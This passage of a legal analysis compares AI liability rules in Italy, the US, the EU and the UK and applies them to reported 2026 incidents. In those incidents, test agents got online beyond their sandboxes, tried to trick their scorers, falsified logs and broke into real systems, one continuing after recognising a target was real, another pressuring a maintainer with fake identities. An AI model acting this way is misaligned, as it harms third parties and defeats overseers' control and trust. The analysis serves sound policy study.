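The company in the running example has released an expert hacking agent onto the internet with its safeguards off. The company would probably not commit the Italian offence, because its agent is not a high-risk system under the AI Act.

The government's report says the decree adopts the Act's definitions, including that of a general-purpose AI model. But Article 437-bis refers only to high-risk systems, which are classified under the Act mainly by their purpose. Some are regulated products or their safety components. Others serve listed purposes in areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and justice. A high score in a hacking test would therefore not be enough to make a model high-risk. Rinaldini stresses that lawyers have to examine each system's features, intended purpose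 and actual use.

The same model could fall within the article if a company built it into a traffic-control system or sold it for sorting job applications, which is Rinaldini's example of a high-risk use that an ordinary business might overlook. Even a badly designed recruitment tool will hardly ever endanger anyone's life. The hacking agent could kill a patient, but the article does not cover it, even at stage 4, when it has entered the hospital's network and the patient has had a narrow escape.

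Tampering covers a few of these cases. If somebody deliberately used the agent to break into the traffic lights and change their timing, they could be guilty under the second paragraph whatever the agent's legal status, because the traffic system is high-risk. But if the agent did this without being asked, its release would make the company guilty only if the company acted with intent. Even gross negligence would not be enough, and the company would normally say it had not expected the attack.

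Suppose instead that the agent counted as high-risk, for example because the company had sold it for managing a power grid, and an engineer switches off its safety filter while it is running. The first paragraph fits this case poorly, because the filter existed when the company put the agent on the market. The fourth paragraph applies only if a professional user intentionally omitted human oversight. A prosecutor might therefore argue that the engineer tampered with the system.

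According to the government's report, the rule on tampering targets people who do not lawfully control the system, which would exclude her. The final text reportedly covers "anyone" who alters a high-risk system, but its title refers to "unlawful" alteration. Meta complained that the draft did not define alteration and might cover routine updates and testing. Rewording the article to expressly punish anyone who disables a required safeguard without authorisation or a good safety reason would solve both problems.

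The offence also largely excludes poor storage of model weights. The technical measures in the first paragraph are those that prevent malfunctions or tampering, and a thief who copies the weights does not change how the original system works. Italy would need a separate storage offence to cover this risk.

### Did Italy need a new crime?

Justice Minister Carlo Nordio defended the offence when the government approved the draft in June 2026. According to Key4biz's *Deepfake, sanzioni per le aziende*, he said that new technology can create gaps in the law and that, because criminal law is not retroactive, the state cannot punish harmful conduct it failed to foresee. He added that further offences might follow as AI developed. The explanatory report gives another reason: criminal penalties should support the European rules where life, public safety or the security of the State is at stake.

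Meta answered that the AI Act already has a complete system of fines and never calls for criminal penalties. In its view, a company could comply with the Act in the other 26 member states and still face prosecution in Italy for the same conduct. It added that engineers who feared prison might limit what their products could do for Italian customers. Meta wrote that Denmark was the only other member state to have introduced criminal provisions when implementing the Act, and that Denmark had used only fines.

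Meta has an obvious interest in avoiding liability, and it exaggerates in places in its submission. It describes the penalty as three to ten years in prison, although the draft reserved that range for tampering that endangered public safety or the State. Its claim about the 26 other countries is also doubtful if *previste* has its narrower meaning, because a developer who has taken every measure the law prescribes has omitted none of them. Still, Parliament could easily have removed the doubt by stating the narrower meaning in the article.

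Meta's main proposal was to punish an omission only if it broke a duty that the AI Act imposed on that person. The government partly moved towards this by treating professional users separately. Adopting the whole proposal would make the offence clearer and fairer, but most of it would have no effect until those duties begin. The proposal also would not address powerful general-purpose agents, because the Act's high-risk duties do not cover them unless someone puts them to a high-risk use.

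Nordio's point about retroactivity is a good reason to deal with those agents soon. If one endangered a hospital tomorrow, Parliament could add such agents to Article 437-bis afterwards, but prosecutors could not apply the new wording to the company that had released the agent.

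## Danger-based AI rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Italy's offence depends on what an AI system is for, so it does not cover the general-purpose hacking agent in the running example. American state laws instead apply to the largest general-purpose models, regardless of their use. The legislatures of California and New York each voted to ban companies from releasing such a model if it was too dangerous, but neither ban took effect.

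### California's bar on dangerous releases

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. According to *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by its supporters, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models before release and protect them against theft.

According to the summary printed with the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the bill would also have barred developers from making a covered model available to the public "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm. A critical harm roughly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure, so a danger to one hospital patient would not have been enough.

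SB 1047's prohibition also covered a company's own use of its model, so the company at stage 3 could not have avoided it by running the agent itself. It exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", so a court would have had to decide whether a test with internet access was reasonable. The abstract rule for AI agents exempts only tests in a closed environment.

A developer could violate the prohibition without hurting anyone, but the state's Attorney General could seek the main civil fine only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, those maximums would be at least $10 million and $30 million. Even if no threat was imminent, the Attorney General could ask a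 court to order the developer to stop.

### When is a risk unreasonable?

SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" standard fits neither of the main German categories, concrete and abstract endangerment. Unlike with a concrete endangerment offence, a developer would have violated SB 1047 by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if nothing went wrong afterwards. But the state would have had to prove more than the release. Drunk driving is an abstract endangerment offence, and the state can prove it with a blood sample. Releasing a safe model was lawful under SB 1047, so the state would have had to show how dangerous the particular model was with its safeguards.

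The bar is therefore most like a suitability offence, except that a Californian court would also have had to consider whether the risk was worth taking.

American judges sometimes decide whether skipping a precaution was unreasonable by comparing its cost with the harm it can be expected to prevent, a method that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Suppose another month of safety work would cost $20 million and would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 3% to 0.5%. The expected saving is 0.025 × $1 billion = $25 million, so skipping the work is unreasonable. If the work would instead cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, the expected saving is $5 million and skipping it looks acceptable. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI disaster differ by much more than a factor of three, so each side in a case could find a respectable expert to support it.

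SB 1047 did not prescribe this method. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts were to consider the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the dangers. These factors are easier to prove than a probability. But comparing developers with each other makes a careless company look better if the rest of the industry is careless too.

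A bar of this kind can forbid a company to release a model that remains too dangerous with every known safeguard in place, which a rule about safeguards cannot do. Such a bar is much closer to what people usually mean by an AI red line.

### New York's bar disappears

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. In its original form, the Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the National Law Review, critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled in certain ways by a developer's use, storage or release of a model.

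The *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, discusses this bar under the heading of strict liability. That label is only partly right, because although the state would not have had to prove that anyone at the company knew of the danger, it would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, which is most of what a negligence case requires.

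Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not bar release. The amendments also dropped an annual independent audit, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers must still publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also lists a ban on false or misleading statements. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*), down from $10 million and $30 million in the original.

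The amendments widened the Act's definition of danger even as they weakened its duties. They lowered the threshold from 100 victims to just over 50. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), they also removed wording under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. These changes would have prohibited more releases if the bar had stayed in place, but now they mainly give companies more risks to write about.

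### Arguments about a bar on release

Many critics of SB 1047 said that no developer could comply. Researchers at Caltech thought it "virtually impossible" to show that a model would never cause a catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* replies that the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it expressly said did not mean certainty. The legislature later replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", and Brookings thinks the misunderstanding probably contributed to the change. Brookings is right about the text, but the researchers had a good scientific point, because testers often miss some of what a model can do.

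Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, objected that safety is a property of applications, not of the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and nobody expects the motor's maker to prevent the bomb. The comparison works for a model that only answers questions about cooking and history, but it is weaker for one that can break into a hospital's computer systems by itself on request, because someone who has a motor must still do most of the work of building a bomb.

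Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. His objection about size is fair, but it is a reason to choose models by what they can do, as the UK institute's hacking tests allow, not to permit dangerous releases. In his objection about settings, he overlooked that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control where people use it.

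This last point also explains why many open-source developers opposed the bill. Users can strip the safeguards from published weights, so for a very capable model the bar might have amounted to a ban on open release. Such a ban would seriously harm independent researchers. Supporters could answer that a check before release is most needed when the release cannot be reversed.

The best argument for a bar on dangerous releases is that it would let the Attorney General go to court before a release, when stopping it can still prevent harm. An uncertain test score or a vague word like "unreasonable" is a better basis for a court order than for a prison sentence. If the court turns out to have been too cautious, the order will only have delayed the company.

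### Holding companies to their own promises

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework for their frontier models. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk, in the definition that CounselStack reproduces, is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage.

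Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework, without having to prove that the failure endangered anyone. In this respect SB 53 works like an abstract endangerment offence, although its penalties are civil. Unlike the French offence in Article 223-1, it makes the developer's own framework enforceable, so the developer writes much of the rule it must follow.

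A strict promise therefore exposes a company to more liability than a vague one. If its framework says that it will never put an agent online without a particular filter, running the agent without that filter at stage 3 is a violation. A violation is much harder to prove if the framework says only that the company will consider appropriate measures. The law also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, though bad publicity might discourage this.

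The duty to report accidents is narrower still. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments limited certain kinds of "critical safety incident" to those that result in harm. Under this duty, a developer must report the theft of its model's weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. A harm rule works worst in this situation, because the developer may never find out what the thief did with the copy. SB 53 does better with a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The developer must report such deception if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt.

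Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits to check whether companies keep their promises. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The maximum penalties are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later.

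These audits could reveal breaches that have no victim to report them. But they check only compliance, so an auditor can truthfully report that a company has complied with a weak policy. None of the three state laws bans a model's release solely because the model is too dangerous.

### The European Union: banned practices and duties for large models

The EU's AI Act combines outright prohibitions with duties to manage risk. The prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since February 2025 and differ in how they treat danger.

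Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans the use of AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre that uses software to detect boredom in its employees' voices breaks the rule even if none of them is harmed. This is an abstract prohibition, because the regulator only has to prove the practice. The ban on manipulation applies only if an AI system materially distorts somebody's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It resembles a suitability offence, because a regulator can act before the harm occurs but has to show that it was reasonably likely.

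Neither prohibition would cover the company's hacking agent as such. Article 55 is more relevant because it applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that the most capable models could do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, but the provider can try to show that its model is an exception. Graul's objection to rebuttable presumptions is weaker here because the presumption leads to a duty to take care, not to a conviction.

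A provider of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The security duty covers the careless storage of weights at stage 2, even if nobody steals them. Unlike Italy's offence, these duties do not depend on a high-risk use. However, they apply to companies that place models on the EU market, so they may not cover an agent that a foreign company runs only for its own use.

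Article 55 does not set a limit on acceptable risk. Companies that sign the Commission's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment is the nearest European equivalent to the prohibition in SB 1047, but signing is voluntary and each company defines "acceptable" for itself, subject to review by the Commission. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

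The Act treats all these breaches as administrative matters, but the fines can be large. Under Article 99, a company that uses a banned practice faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model under Article 101, by up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, if it broke its duties intentionally or negligently. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. A fine that large would make it foolish to skip the €4 million of testing and repairs in the earlier example, but a $1 million penalty in California would not.

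### Britain's rejected chatbot offences

Britain came closest to using criminal law. On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted, against the government's wishes, to add a group of chatbot offences to the Crime and Policing Bill. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's online safety, had proposed them.

One clause in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, such as tactics for a terrorist attack or encouragement of activity that threatens public safety. It was also an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing the risk of its producing such content, or to find that risk and do nothing about it before release. Another clause covered illegal content generally, and harmful content shown to children. The maximum penalty was five years in prison, and directors who consented to the offence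 could be convicted along with their company.

These were abstract offences, because nobody had to act on the chatbot's advice or even be upset by it for an offence to be committed. Lord Clement-Jones, who supported them, called them "strict offences" in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The offence of supplying an untested chatbot is the most promising, because it would remove the incentive not to test.

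The offence based on output was much too broad. A chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day and produces forbidden content in one in a million of them would give 100 forbidden answers every day, so even a very careful company would constantly commit the offence. It would have to rely on a defence that required proof that it had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a way to report bad content. A blood alcohol limit would be equally unfair if it applied to a bus company whenever any of its thousands of drivers had a drink, however well the company supervised them.

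The drafting had other problems. The defence for testing covered only tests of whether a product complied with legislation or guidance, so a university researcher studying how chatbots fail might not have qualified. Read literally, one provision on companion chatbots required companies to ensure that the chatbot used language suggesting that the relationship should exclude all others, though the drafters presumably meant the opposite.

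Kidron argued that families had nowhere to get help, because the police do not regard a chatbot as a person and so have no perpetrator to pursue, and the regulator has no duty to deal with individual complaints. In the March debate, published on Parallel Parliament, she cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan violent attacks. She also said that the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, had so far led to one fine of £55,000. Her claim was out of date, since the regulator had fined a pornography company £1 million in December 2025, but enforcement was still modest.

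The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots by regulation. Lord Hanson, the minister, told the Lords in April that everyone wanted to protect children and that the dispute was over what would be most effective and enforceable. Kidron answered that the planned regulations did not deal with enforcement or redress. The government had the better case on drafting, because a regulator can require a company to have good systems without making every bad answer a crime. But Kidron was right to complain about delay, because the government was asking for a power to make rules it had not yet written.

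MPs rejected the chatbot offences on 14 April (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). On 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on them and lost by 121 votes to 115 (UK Parliament, 2026, *Crime and Policing Bill*). The Commons substitute requires ministers to report on their progress by the end of 2026, unless they have laid draft regulations by then. The bill became law on 29 April without the offences.

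Parliament was willing to use criminal law for some AI tools. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) notes that the same Act creates offences aimed at AI generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material. The law can target these tools themselves because a tool built to make such images has hardly any legitimate use. A rule about safeguards suits a general chatbot better, since it is useful to millions of people and occasionally dangerous.

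### Lying to the regulator about a self-driving car

The law commissions' proposal to punish companies that hide safety information became part of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under section 24, a self-driving car company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information when required. It has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Anyone who destroys or alters the information to keep it from the government also commits an offence. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

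Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the car is likely to travel. The prosecution does not have to show that the car was dangerous, so hiding a worrying test report is an offence even if the test turns out to have been faulty. The wrong is preventing the regulator from judging the danger for itself. In California, a frontier developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk does something similar, but faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million.

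Section 25 raises the maximum to 14 years if someone dies or suffers serious injury. The prosecution must prove that accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of accident, and that an accident of this kind caused the death or injury. Suppose a company hides a report that its cars fail to detect cyclists at dusk. It can be guilty of the aggravated offence if one of the cars kills a cyclist at dusk, but only of the basic offence if someone dies because a faulty brake makes a car hit a parked lorry at noon.

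This deals with causation neatly, because the prosecution does not have to prove that the regulator would have read the report, understood it and taken the cars off the road in time. The company still has a defence if it proves that its offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk, for instance because it had repaired the fault before the crash. The approach is fairer than the German offence of taking part in a brawl, because the accident must match the risk that the company concealed. It would also transfer easily to AI agents. The official text marks sections 24 and 25 as prospective, meaning that they are not yet in force.

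### The rules compared

| Rule | Status | What triggers it | Must danger be shown in the case? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, bar on release | Vetoed in 2024 | Using or releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes, but no victim; the main fine required harm or an imminent threat | Civil |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Amended before taking effect | Deploying a model despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes, but no victim | Civil |
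| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Breaking duties to publish, report and be truthful | Generally no | Civil, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Breaking similar duties or the company's own framework | Generally no; some reporting duties require actual harm | Civil, up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Breaking similar duties, or failing to have an audit | Generally no | Civil, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
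| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | Engaging in a banned practice | Usually no; likely harm for manipulation | Administrative, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Failing to test, reduce risks, report incidents or secure the model | No actual danger to anyone | Administrative, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
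| Lords' chatbot offences | Rejected in April 2026 | Supplying a chatbot that produces forbidden content or that nobody has assessed | No | Criminal, up to 5 years |
| Automated Vehicles Act, section 24 | Passed, not yet in force | Giving false safety information or withholding it | No | Criminal, up to 5 years |
| Automated Vehicles Act, section 25 | Passed, not yet in force | The section 24 offence, followed by an accident of the kind concealed | Death or serious injury | Criminal, up to 14 years |

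## The 2026 AI incidents under possession, endangerment and harm rules

Between April and July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The rules drafted for the running example did not exist then, but each would have applied at a different point in these incidents.

In this section, a possession rule bans having a model with a listed ability, such as expert hacking. The abstract rule is the one drafted earlier, which bans running a listed system online without a required safeguard. The classifications below are legal analysis, and no court has made any of them.

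### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI trained several such models in May and June. It had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from each other, but they began leaving each other messages on an internal server, and on 26 May one of them got online. On 4 July their activity brought that server down. OpenAI rebuilt it and by 8 July had resumed testing the models' hacking ability, with weaker safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to know what the models could do.

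*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly looking for ways to trick the program that scored their tests. On 9 July, one agent took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Two days later, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

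A possession rule would probably have applied first, in May or June, when training gave the model its hacking ability. But OpenAI could not have known exactly when that happened, and it ran the July tests partly to find out what its models could do. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the model's weights. That removed most of the danger, but under a possession rule it would have remained guilty until it deleted them.

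The abstract rule arguably applied from 26 May, and much more clearly from 8 July. In May, OpenAI could have argued that it reasonably believed the environment was closed. This defence is weaker for July, because one of its teams had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were. That may excuse those individuals, but it should not protect the company from a fine, because the company was responsible for passing on such a warning.

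The abstract rule relies on a list, and an agency can hardly list a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. OpenAI describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A better rule would treat a new model as listed if it is about as large as a listed one, until tests show that it is less dangerous.

A concrete endangerment rule or a harm rule that protects life would not have applied, since neither investigation found that anyone's life was in danger. If the rules protect computer systems, both would have applied on 9 July, when the agent took over part of the Modal customer's application. The danger became harm almost immediately, so the concrete rule would have given the authorities hardly any more time than the harm rule. The abstract rule would have given them at least a day and perhaps six weeks.

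OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* would give a prosecutor some help in proving causation, because it states that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Detection does not by itself stop an attack, but this one lasted for days, so somebody would have had time to intervene.

The logs would be less reliable than prosecutors might hope, because agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. An offence that obliges companies to keep logs should therefore require logs that the agent cannot alter. The outside evidence is also incomplete. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report, and they did not examine the incidents during training. The account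 of what happened in May therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The company had no reason to invent facts that make it look careless, but it may have left some out.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the real internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. The models were running without the usual filters and monitoring against misuse.

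The most serious breach involved Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs it attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took passwords and other credentials, and gained access to several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's network. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

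Possession rules and capability thresholds would have been of doubtful use against these breaches. According to Anthropic, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, did the most damage. A list of models with expert hacking skills might not have included it. These tests were dangerous because an ordinary hacking agent had instructions to attack something and an open connection to the internet. A suitability rule would cover this better, because the court would consider what the system could do in that setting.

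The abstract rule would have applied from April to any of the models on the list. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, so a charge requiring recklessness would have failed. Under a negligence standard, a conviction would be quite likely. Anthropic accepts that carefully checking the connection beforehand and monitoring it live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A statute should also name the party responsible for those checks, since one company supplied the model and the other supplied the environment.

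The malicious package is much like the driver on the blind corner. Anyone could have installed it during that hour, and Anthropic had no control over who did. If one of the 15 systems had controlled equipment in an intensive care unit, the same act might have put patients in concrete danger.

A rule against harming computer systems would also have applied from April, but probably nobody would have enforced it. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic discovered the breaches by searching its own records, and legal protection for prompt reports would encourage other companies to do the same.

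### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Florida has since cited an episode involving an Australian government health system in its case against OpenAI, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*.

If the law protects confidential data, a harm rule would have applied as soon as the agent opened the files, even if it did nothing with them. If the law protects life, reading a file would not normally breach a harm rule or a concrete endangerment rule. The answer might be different if the agent had been able to change records that doctors rely on for treatment.

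The abstract rule would have applied when the agent went online, but only if it was a listed system and a required safeguard was off. If every required safeguard was on and the agent still got in, OpenAI would have complied with the rule, and the official checklist was inadequate. A suitability rule could still apply, but an agent that can open a badly protected file could not necessarily kill somebody or shut down an essential service.

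### The tests with live internet access

According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most a model could do. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

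In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but he refused. When AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, they stopped all the runs within an hour. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

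A possession rule would have applied to the developers when they trained models with a listed ability. It would also have applied to AISI if access to someone else's model counts as possession. The abstract endangerment rule would have applied to AISI from the start of its first run with a listed model, and would also have covered the uneventful runs with such models.

This is a difficult case under the German near-accident test for concrete endangerment. Reviewing proposed code is a normal safeguard for an open-source project, and it worked here. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The project was probably safe if the reviewer normally rejects code of this kind, but if he nearly approved it, there is a good case that the project's software was in danger, though nobody's life was. AISI found no real-world harm,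 so a harm rule would probably not have applied.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are uncertain, because AISI had accidentally made some tasks seem impossible and some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The figures would still matter more in a later case, because a company that knew them and ran Mythos 5 in the same way could hardly claim that an attack was unforeseeable.

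### The shooting in Florida

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. On 21 April 2026 Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. According to Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026), the student accused of the shooting had asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and when the student union was busiest. Under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime can count as a principal, like the person who commits it.

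A harm rule would have applied on the day of the shooting, and the only dispute is over OpenAI's part in it. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Because it is not, prosecutors would normally need to find somebody at OpenAI who knowingly helped the gunman. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* quotes the company's statement that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". In a civil case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

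An endangerment offence might not have made this case easier. The abstract rule for agents would not cover a chatbot that only answers questions. A list of forbidden answers would not help much, because a student planning lunch might also ask when the union is busiest. Only someone who read the questions together would have seen the danger. A concrete rule would have applied when the gunman was about to shoot, which would have been too late to help.

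As of late November 2026, the criminal investigation appears to have led to no charges against OpenAI. A news report on 25 November covered the company's request to dismiss amended civil claims by survivors and victims' families (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Uthmeier is also suing OpenAI on behalf of the state. In September he asked the court to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request relies partly on incidents in which agents broke into other companies' servers and entered government websites (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Florida is therefore pursuing OpenAI for a harm in its criminal investigation and for a danger in its civil case. Uthmeier has also proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots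 engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). That proposal is closer to a harm rule.

### When each rule would have applied

The table assumes that each rule was in force and that the defendant was at fault. "Systems" means computer systems and the data on them.

| Case | Possession rule | Abstract rule for agents | Concrete rule | Harm rule |
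|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Probably May or June, during training | Arguably 26 May, clearly by 8 July | Systems: 9 July. Life: never, on known facts | Systems: 9 July. Life: never |
| Anthropic's three breaches | When each model gained a listed ability, if it did | From April, for listed models | Systems: from April. Life: never, on known facts | Systems: from April. Life: never, on known facts |
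| Medicare portal | Before June, if the model had a listed ability | When a listed agent went online, if a required safeguard was off | Systems: June. Life: probably never | Systems: June. Life: probably never |
| AISI's tests | When the developers trained models with a listed ability | By 25 July | Systems: arguably 25–28 July. Life: never, on known facts | Probably never |
| Florida shooting | Probably never | Never | Life: 17 April 2025, just before the shooting | Life: 17 April 2025 |

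The choice of protected interest changes the results more than the choice between a concrete endangerment rule and a harm rule. A law that protects only life would have covered none of the four agent cases until somebody's life was in danger, however many companies the agents broke into. If the law protects every computer system, the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases become harm cases, and even a minor intrusion could count as harm.

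A sensible compromise is to reserve long prison sentences for danger to life or to essential services such as hospitals and power supplies, and to punish damage to other systems mainly with fines. Under this rule, none of the agent incidents would justify a long sentence on the known facts. That seems right because, although the companies were careless, nobody was hurt and they meant to test their models rather than attack anyone.

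### Deploying and operating

Politicians often speak of banning the "deployment" of dangerous AI. If deployment means releasing a system to customers or the public, such a ban would not have covered the tests at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI. OpenAI did not even plan to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

A rule should therefore apply to operating a system, meaning running it in a way that lets it take actions on computers, whether for a customer, during training or in a test. Training has to be included because OpenAI's agents first got online during a training run. Whoever controls the run should count as the operator. In AISI's tests that was AISI, which chose to open the internet connection and switch off the filters.

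California's vetoed SB 1047 came close to this approach, but it exempted "reasonable evaluation". Much of a case about Hugging Face would therefore probably have been about whether it was reasonable to resume hacking tests within days of agents bringing down an internal server. OpenAI could have argued that other testers worked in much the same way, since AISI, a government body, describes its own permissive settings as common practice.

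The main objection to an operating rule is that it covers much ordinary research. The list and the requirement of access to outside networks reduce this problem, but they do not protect the people who most need to run dangerous models.

### An exception for safety testing

AISI's tests produced some of the best evidence about how these models behave. An agent may look much safer than it is when its filters are on and it can't reach anything outside the laboratory. Without an exception to the abstract rule, AISI would have had to give up these tests or break the law, and the public would know less about Mythos 5.

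The abstract rule already allows tests in a closed environment, but this is not enough. OpenAI and Anthropic both thought that their environments were closed, and some tests need tools from the internet. Exempting everything that a company calls a test would be worse, because the attack on Hugging Face happened during a genuine test. The exception should therefore depend on the precautions:

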